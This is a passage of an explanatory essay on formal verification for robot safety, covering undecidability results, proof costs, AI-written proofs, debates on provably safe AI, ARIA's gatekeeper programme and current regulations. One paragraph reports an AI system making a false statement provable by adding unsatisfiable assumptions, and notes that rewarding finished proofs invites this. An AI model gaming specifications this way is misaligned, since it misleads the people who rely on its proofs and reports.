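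Those who rely on operating records could accept the same document as a design target, but not as the measure of success. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault, and a pedestrian's injury is just as bad if the car followed its rules. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that regulations use different notions of safety and that some incidents are inevitable in open traffic. On this view, a specification is good enough only if its owner revises it when behaviour it permits hurts people.

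Under either position, operators could test a specification by recording every injury that occurs while the robot meets it, and comparing the rate with that of careful human drivers in the same places. If robots that meet the specification injure people at a higher rate, it leaves too much of the risk to others. In a warehouse, the employer and staff could agree on passive friendly safety and measure how quickly people there react. On a public street, somebody other than the manufacturer should choose the numbers in the specification, because many of the people who bear the remaining risk never agreed to share the road with a robot.

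## What proofs cost and what no algorithm can decide

Engineers who have an agreed specification and a model they trust still need to find a proof. For some kinds of model, no general method of finding one can exist, however fast the computer. For others, a method exists but takes too much computing time or expert work. AI cannot provide a general method where none can exist, but it has greatly reduced the work that many proofs require.

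### A computer made of clocks

A hybrid automaton describes a hybrid system as a finite set of modes, such as "drive" and "brake", with a rule in each mode for how quantities like distance change. The reachability problem asks whether the automaton can ever enter a given state, such as a collision. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every hybrid automaton in a finite time.

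The proof shows that an automaton with a few clocks can simulate a counter machine. This machine has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test whether a counter is zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every counter machine whether it will halt.

The automaton stores the number u as a clock reading of 2^(1−u) seconds:

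| Counter | Clock reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 s |
| 1 | 1 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 0.25 s |

To subtract 1 from the counter, the automaton doubles the clock reading. If the reading is 0.5 s, the automaton lets another variable grow at 2 units per second for 0.5 s, reaching 1. It then slows that variable to 1 unit per second and uses it to set the clock to 1 s. Using the two rates in the opposite order halves the reading, which adds 1 to the counter.

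If the automaton enters its "collision" state exactly when the counter machine halts, a tool that could solve every reachability problem could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Very little is needed for this. Clocks plus a single stopwatch, a timer that can pause and resume, are enough. A robot that records how long its motor has run has such a timer. Henzinger and colleagues also found where the boundary lies:

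| Model | Example | Can one algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Robot on a six-cell grid | Yes |
| Clocks that all run at the same rate | Deadlines for joining a convoy | Yes |
| Quantities that change at rates within fixed ranges, never depend on each other, and reset whenever their range changes | Computers whose clocks drift slightly | Yes |
| Clocks and one stopwatch | Motor-hours timer | No |
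| General hybrid systems | Robot that steers and brakes | No |

The classes of models for which an algorithm can always decide whether a robot could reach an unsafe state typically require a variable to reset when the rule for how it changes is switched. A robot's position does not reset when the robot starts to brake, so most models of motion fall outside these classes.

Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for the class of models that Henzinger and colleagues studied. No single procedure can work for every model in the class, but many individual models are easy to verify. For a large part of the class, a search will eventually find any collision that can happen. If no collision is possible, the search may run forever, so after a week without an answer an engineer can't tell whether the robot is safe or the search needs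 more time.

The theorem also implies that, for any reliable proof system whose proofs a computer can check, some safe models of this kind have no safety proof in that system. If every safe model had one, an engineer could run two searches side by side, one for a collision and one through all possible proofs in order of length. One of them would always succeed, which would solve the reachability problem, and the theorem rules that out.

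### How engineers get round the theorem

Imitating a counter machine requires perfect precision. A counter value of 100 corresponds to a clock reading of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ seconds, far too short for any robot to measure. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) gives another example. For systems with only clocks, reachability is decidable if the constants in the conditions are fractions, but undecidable if they are 1 and √2. No measurement on a real machine could distinguish √2 from a fraction close to it.

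Some solvers therefore allow a small error. They report either that a collision is impossible, which is exact, or that one might happen if the numbers in the model changed by up to some δ. Such a solver always finishes in principle if the time, the number of mode changes and the range of each quantity are limited. If a robot stops 1 mm from a wall and δ is 1 cm, the solver will report a possible collision. This is a false alarm about the model, but few engineers would want to rely on a 1 mm margin.

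Over-approximation replaces the robot's exact motion with a simpler set of possible motions that includes it. A robot that brakes from 2 m/s at 2 m/s² stops after 1 m. Suppose a tool records only that the speed is between 1 and 2 m/s for the first half second and between 0 and 1 m/s for the next. It must then allow for a stopping distance of up to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 m. With ten steps of a tenth of a second, the figure falls to 1.1 m. If a wall is 1.2 m away, the two-step version raises a false alarm, while the ten-step version proves that the robot stops in time.

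Interactive proof does not require a computer to find the proof alone. The equations of the ground-robot theorem fall outside the classes that an algorithm can always decide, but people supplied the invariant and KeYmaera X checked it. Platzer notes that the prover can also generate some invariants itself. It is not guaranteed to find one, but a wrong suggestion is harmless because the proof then fails.

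### Ten billion combinations

An algorithm can always check a finite model, but the check can take too long. Suppose a robot has ten components, including a battery, a gripper and a route planner, and each can be in ten states. If every combination can occur, the model has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) combinations. A model checker that examines a million combinations per second needs just under three hours. With 11 components it needs 28 hours, and with 15 it needs about 32 years.

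Abstraction merges states. If ten battery levels become "enough to get home" and "not enough", and the other nine components are also reduced to two values each, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain. The smaller model permits everything the detailed one does, so a safety proof for the smaller model holds for both. But the smaller model also permits behaviour that the detailed one rules out. A robot that starts with "enough" charge may still have "enough" after any move, so in the abstract model it can drive forever without recharging. This endless drive is a counterexample to the claim that the robot eventually returns to its charger, so the proof fails, although the real battery would run down. Tools can check a counterexample against the detailed model and, if that model rules it out, split a merged state and try again.

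Assume-guarantee reasoning checks each component separately, replacing the others with an assumption about their behaviour. Ten components with ten states each then need ten searches of ten states, plus any states the assumptions add. Dennis and colleagues used this approach for the robot that finds survivors and the robot that lifts rubble off them.

Engineers have to find assumptions that are strong enough to be useful but weak enough to be true. They also need to be careful when two components rely on each other. Suppose a planner keeps the speed below 2 m/s while its map is up to date, and the map stays up to date while the speed is below 2 m/s. Both conditions will always hold if they hold at the start and each component's next step depends only on what the other has done so far. The same reasoning fails for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. If two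 robots meet at a doorway and each is guaranteed to go through once the other has gone, both can wait forever without violating their guarantees.

Checking components separately can also miss an effect that nobody included in the assumptions, such as a gripper motor that draws so much current that the laser scanner restarts.

### The price of one kernel

The best-known example of how much work a proof used to take is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. It has about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a machine-checked proof shows this code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

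That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about two verified lines of C per person per working day. If the effort grew only in proportion to code size, verifying 100,000 lines of robot software would take 230 person-years. Proofs about motion have also needed much expert work, including 868 human interactions for the waypoint study's safety and liveness proofs. With this much work involved, few companies would verify software they expected to change within a month.

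### What AI has changed

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that proofs that once took experts years are now practical for ordinary projects.

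The project started from fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already had for the libraries. These tests feed a program many random inputs to try to make it crash. The team turned each test into a specification that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction. Claude then tried to prove the specifications, and the theorem prover Rocq checked its proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a test enters a library, that Claude could not prove some other specifications, and that the work took a few weeks.

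The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

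The property is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, since a route planner that never crashes can still plan a route through a wall. The model also assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, no dynamic linking and a RISC-V processor that works correctly, but most people run these libraries on other processors. Robot software usually runs many threads at once and exchanges data with sensors and motors, so much of it would fall outside this model.

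Other teams are removing some of these restrictions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete run of a program on the x86 processors that most PCs use. A text-comparison routine takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting and 316 in the x86 one. The proof still assumes one specific processor and a single thread.

In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, on ARM processors. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Proofs about hardware now take less human work too. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proofs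 for a processor design and found behaviour that its specification did not allow, while people reviewed roughly 500 lines of generated definitions.

The same methods should help with robots wherever the hard step is finding something a prover can check. An AI system can propose an invariant for a steering robot, and KeYmaera X will reject the proof if the invariant is wrong. Fan and colleagues already use a language model to write specifications for single robot actions in Lean. But AI systems are algorithms too, so none can decide safety for every hybrid system.

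### Where the difficulty goes

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that the bottleneck has moved to models and specifications now that proofs are easy to produce, because a prover cannot check whether either is the right one.

They give evidence that AI often gets these parts wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude returned essentially the published description of the algorithm behind Etcd, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

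A specification can also be provable only because its assumptions can never hold. In another test, researchers gave an AI system the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. The system restricted x to whole numbers, none of which satisfy 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable. A robot's safety theorem would be useless for the same reason if it assumed that the brakes decelerate the robot at no less than 2 m/s² and also at less than 1 m/s². Rewarding an AI system for every finished proof gives it an incentive to add such assumptions.

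Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, proposes dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and always naming the proved properties instead. Readers used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on the proof and other researchers had examined it. Even then, Keles points out, seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert had bugs. A proof that took an afternoon gives readers less reason to assume that anyone checked the specification.

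Supporters of AI-written proofs can answer that models are often crude because proving anything about better ones took too much work. Mitsch and colleagues proved separate theorems for errors in position, speed and braking. If proofs took little work, a team could combine them, add skidding and sloping floors, and prove the result again whenever a test exposed a mismatch. Tolmach and Klaus themselves write that AI has made new targets feasible, and that engineers can run a formal model and the real program on the same inputs to find differences.

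When proofs take little effort, engineers can also easily check for empty theorems. They can try to prove that the assumptions can all be true together and that the robot can move. They can then change the required gap from 0.20 m to 0.19 m and confirm that the safety proof fails. If it still succeeds, the model or the specification has an error.

People may not need to write every specification by hand either. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a program that generates specifications for a family of tasks, so people define correctness once and reuse the definition. The company reports that this made verification 350 times faster than manual work. However, the tasks were translations from one proof language to another, where "correct" means the same thing every time. A rule about stopping distances could also be reused across a fleet of similar robots, but a new site may contain a danger the rule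 doesn't cover.

The counter-argument is convincing for a robot's software and for physics that engineers already understand, but less so for the robot's surroundings. The teams that verified compiled code avoided much of the modelling problem by working with machine instructions, whose behaviour is defined in the processor's manual. No such manual exists for wet floors or pedestrians, so engineers still have to measure them. Showing that at most one hard stop in a million departs from the braking model takes about three million stops. Even if an AI system can redo the proof overnight, those stops would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day.

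## Whether proof should be a condition of deployment

Regulators must decide which robots to allow into workplaces and onto streets while specialists still disagree about models, sensors and specifications. Some researchers want the law to require a proof, or at least a proven limit on risk, before a powerful AI system is deployed. None of the main safety rules for robots and driverless cars currently requires a formal proof.

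### No proof, no permission

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, take the strictest position. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly anything a person can, but their plan also covers the machines that such AI might control. A drone, for example, would contain secure hardware that kept it on the ground unless its software supplied a proof of safety. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little effort, and no AI system, however capable, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write the proof, and rely only on a small program that checks it.

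They compare this with medicine, where a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a drug. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with at least a quantitative safety bound. Drug companies test a drug on progressively larger groups of volunteers and keep watching for side effects after it goes on sale. This doesn't prove that the drug is safe, so the comparison supports a weaker rule than the one for drones.

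Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would accept a proven limit on the probability of harm as well as a proof that harm never happens. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to carry the burden of showing that a system is safe. The guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
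- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part. For the verifier, improvised testing is level 1 and a proven upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

One example is a driverless car. Its specification is a ranked set of traffic and safety rules, and its world model covers the car's own parts, other road users and the weather. The car also has runtime monitors and a fallback with a shorter specification that depends on weaker assumptions. A second example, a household robot, is worked out in much less detail. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which engineers would have to define before anyone could prove it.

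They also show how an error in the world model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each. Over ten minutes the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.4%, but over an eight-hour shift that lower bound drops to 75%. To reach 99.9% for the whole shift, the chance of error per decision would have to be about one in 290 million, and engineers would need a great deal of data to justify a figure that small.

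### What the critics deny

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that formal verification finds software errors but expects no strong guarantees about physical machines in the near future. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

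Dickson also points out that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, yet nobody sells one. The data needed to describe the starting state of a complicated situation often can't be obtained, and AI has so far helped much more with finding proofs than with building models. Even a perfect proof only describes a design, and a buyer has no easy way to tell whether a machine matches it. A worn brake pad or a substituted sensor could be enough to make a robot differ from the design that was proved safe.

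Supporters reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme in this area, notes that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Ammann suggests using cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware to help ensure that the machine matches the proof. These could show that nobody has changed the software, but they would not detect physical wear, such as a worn brake.

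Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that learned to play in simulation. Its developers could not easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, which Dickson doesn't deny, but it doesn't show that such a model can support a guarantee.

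The two sides are closer on robots than the titles of their papers suggest. Ammann concedes that the approach suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids better than problems that depend on what individual people do, which a household robot faces constantly. The ground-robot theorem partly avoids this difficulty because it assumes only that people stay below a top speed. It can be used to keep a moving robot from hitting someone, but not to determine whether that person needs help.

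One commenter on Ammann's reply, whom Dalrymple's group had offered co-authorship of the original paper, called the plan "vaporware" and argued that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. This argument doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the conditions hold, but it is a reasonable objection to the word "guaranteed", which most people would take to mean that nothing can go wrong.

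Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software tools but argues that building them instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. A company that spends a year verifying its robot may well lose customers to one that doesn't. This gives reason to doubt that companies will produce proofs voluntarily, but it is also the best argument for a legal requirement, which would impose the cost on all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall once developers can reuse models and specifications.

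### The missing demonstration

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to provide the kind of demonstration that critics were asking for. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by Dalrymple, began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build agreement to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that blocks any action without a valid safety certificate. In 2025, nine teams were working on such guarantees for safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

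The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical equipment, although first-round projects could continue to their scheduled end.

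ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives a further reason. The programme's original plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one.

In May 2026 Ammann's new programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, called timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. By then ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof, and Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. "Robotics in human environments" appears only in a long list of possible uses. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

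None of this shows that guarantees for physical machines failed, because ARIA changed course for other reasons. But Dickson's challenge to produce a working example remains largely unanswered. ARIA's doubts about enforcement apply less to robots than to AI models, because anyone can copy an openly available model, while a robot is a physical product that inspectors can examine and regulators can recall.

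### What the rules require now

Present rules rely mainly on risk assessment, testing and documented argument. They differ in how much they let a proof contribute:

| Rule | Main evidence | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Risk assessment, inspection, tests and reliability figures | No specific role |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must balance (in development) | Not yet settled | No requirement so far |
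| UL 4600, autonomous products | An assurance case that an independent assessor reviews | Accepted as evidence |
| DO-333, aviation software | Formal analysis together with tests | Accepted in place of some tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and technical documents, with outside assessment for some machines | No specific role |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Audit of the manufacturer's safety documents, and track and road tests | No specific role |
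| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Safety documents, audits, tests and reports from service | No specific role |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation against a legal standard of safe driving | No specific role |
| US federal vehicle rules | The manufacturer's own certification, crash reports and recalls | No specific role |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, sets reliability levels for safety functions such as the emergency stop. At performance level d, which is common for these robots, engineers must estimate that a safety function will fail dangerously less than once per million hours. They base this estimate on the circuit design and component data, so it does not show that the robot will stop in time.

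An emergency stop that cuts the power can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. An ISO committee is therefore working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. A proof that such a robot can crouch safely or control its fall would be useful, though it would depend on assumptions about the floor and the robot's load.

Aviation has the clearest rules for using proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets a developer replace certain tests with formal analysis if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The developer must also justify the assumptions behind the analysis and still test the program on the target hardware. The proof counts as evidence for specific claims about the software, and other evidence must show that the aircraft's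 requirements are right.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires developers to argue that their product is acceptably safe and to address a long list of possible gaps. It leaves the choice of evidence largely to them, so they can use a proof to support a claim but don't have to.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function, the manufacturer must involve an outside body in approving the machine. The regulation also requires control systems to keep such a machine within its defined task and range of movement. A proof about the machine's motion could help show this, but manufacturers may use other evidence.

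Automated road vehicles are usually compared with a competent human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government announced small passenger pilots from 2026 and planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and 2022 amendments raised their maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, based mainly on a safety case and monitoring in service.

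The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit through test driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on other evidence before release, and proofs could supply some of it.

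The United States does not generally require federal approval of driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can order crash reports and recalls afterwards. Some states, including California, require permits. The federal system depends heavily on finding problems once vehicles are in service, as it did with Cruise.

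A law that required only "a proof" would be a poor replacement for any of these rules, because a company could satisfy it by proving that its software never crashes. The law would have to name the property to be proved and require evidence for the proof's assumptions, and somebody competent would have to review both. A requirement that a robot's verified stopping rule allow for its measured braking distance would be much harder to evade.

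### How a proof enters an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe for this site", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Consider a robot that wanders around a site, sniffs the air for dangerous gas, and drops a flag and stops when it finds some. Part of its assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
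|---|---|
| The sensor detects the gas at dangerous concentrations | Laboratory tests |
| The software orders a flag whenever it identifies the gas | Formal proof |
| The flag drops when the software orders it | Trials with the hardware |
| People who see the flag stay away | Training and site rules |

A proof supports only one of these claims, and a failure of any of the others could still leave someone breathing the gas.

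Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, use this robot to show how software can produce evidence for such a case. They describe the robot's control software in RoboChart, a language of state diagrams with precise mathematical meanings. The method has four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites each requirement in restricted English, using a template. "If a dangerous gas is detected, the robot shall flag" becomes a statement that the flag command follows whenever the stop message arrives.
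2. A program translates the statement into an assertion that a proof tool can check.
3. A suitable tool checks the assertion against the RoboChart model. FDR, a model checker for communicating programs, handles the order and timing of events. PRISM handles probabilities, and the theorem prover Isabelle can show that the software never gets stuck with no possible next step.
4. Another program inserts the result into the assurance case under the claim it supports.

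Only the first step needs a person. If engineers change the software model, the tools can repeat the other steps, so the assurance case doesn't keep relying on a proof about an old version. Yan and colleagues also apply the method to a mail-delivery robot, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a high-voltage controller, and a screw-removing robot that adapts when it meets a new type of screw. They suggest that an adaptive robot could check a proposed change this way before accepting it.

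The gas robot's requirements show how much depends on the manual step. The part of the software that analyses gas readings sends the stop message. If it misses the gas, it sends no message, and the robot satisfies the formal requirement without dropping a flag.

A second requirement is that the robot must record an obstacle's location within one time unit. The formal version requires the robot to read its odometer within that time. An odometer measures how far the robot has travelled, not where the obstacle is. The reading may be enough for this robot's purposes, but an engineer has to judge that, because the proof tool checks only the formal version.

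People also have to decide which hazards belong in the assurance case. A standard example that Yan and colleagues reproduce includes the assumption "All hazards have been identified". Smith and Koopman would object to this assumption, and no result from FDR or Isabelle can support it. An assurance case has the advantage of stating the assumption explicitly, so a regulator can ask what the developer did to justify it.

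Evidence from hardware can also correct the formal part of a safety case. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers formalised 20 requirements for the arm and checked them with proofs and runtime monitors, but some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical equipment.

### Releasing robots in stages

Many engineers would neither wait for a complete proof nor release a robot everywhere after a successful test. They would expand its use in steps and make each step depend on evidence from the last. For a delivery robot, the steps might be:

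| Where the robot works | Who faces the risk | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test site | Staff who have agreed to take part | Proof of the stopping rule, and measurements of brakes and sensors |
| One warehouse | Trained employees | Few failed assumptions, and every failure explained |
| A few streets, with remote staff watching | The public | No serious injuries, and no new kind of failure left unresolved |
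| A whole city | The public | Continued reporting, with a right to stop the fleet |

In this plan, proof can remove known dangers before anybody outside the company meets the robot, while monitoring is meant to catch dangers that the model left out. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest permitting a system to operate only for a limited time. When the permission expires, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the developer has verified it again. A regulator could then withdraw a robot without having to prove that it had become dangerous.

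Expanding a fleet in small steps limits the possible harm. Suppose ten robots work for 1,000 hours each and injure nobody. With 95% confidence, their injury rate is below three per 10,000 hours. At that upper limit, expanding to 100,000 hours would lead to about 30 injuries, while doubling the original hours would lead to about six. Stopping the fleet after the first serious injury would limit the harm further, unless many robots failed at once.

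Critics object that the public still bears the early risk. Volunteers in a drug trial know about the trial and can refuse to take part, but a pedestrian can't refuse to share a pavement with a robot and may not even know that the company is still collecting evidence. The company keeps most of the profit if the robot works, while a stranger may suffer the injury that reveals a fault. Testing on closed sites reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because the trained adults there don't behave like toddlers and the first public street will present situations that didn't arise in testing.

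The usual argument against requiring proof before deployment is that delay also harms people. This is a serious concern with driverless cars, since human drivers kill people every day and fleet safety records suggest that a good system can prevent many injuries. The argument is much weaker for a delivery robot that replaces somebody walking with a bag. Few people will come to harm if that robot is deployed a year later, so a regulator can reasonably demand more evidence before its first public trip, including proofs of whatever properties its makers can state precisely. The people who live on the trial streets should also have a say in whether the trial goes ahead, and should be able to claim compensation without having to show what went wrong inside the robot.
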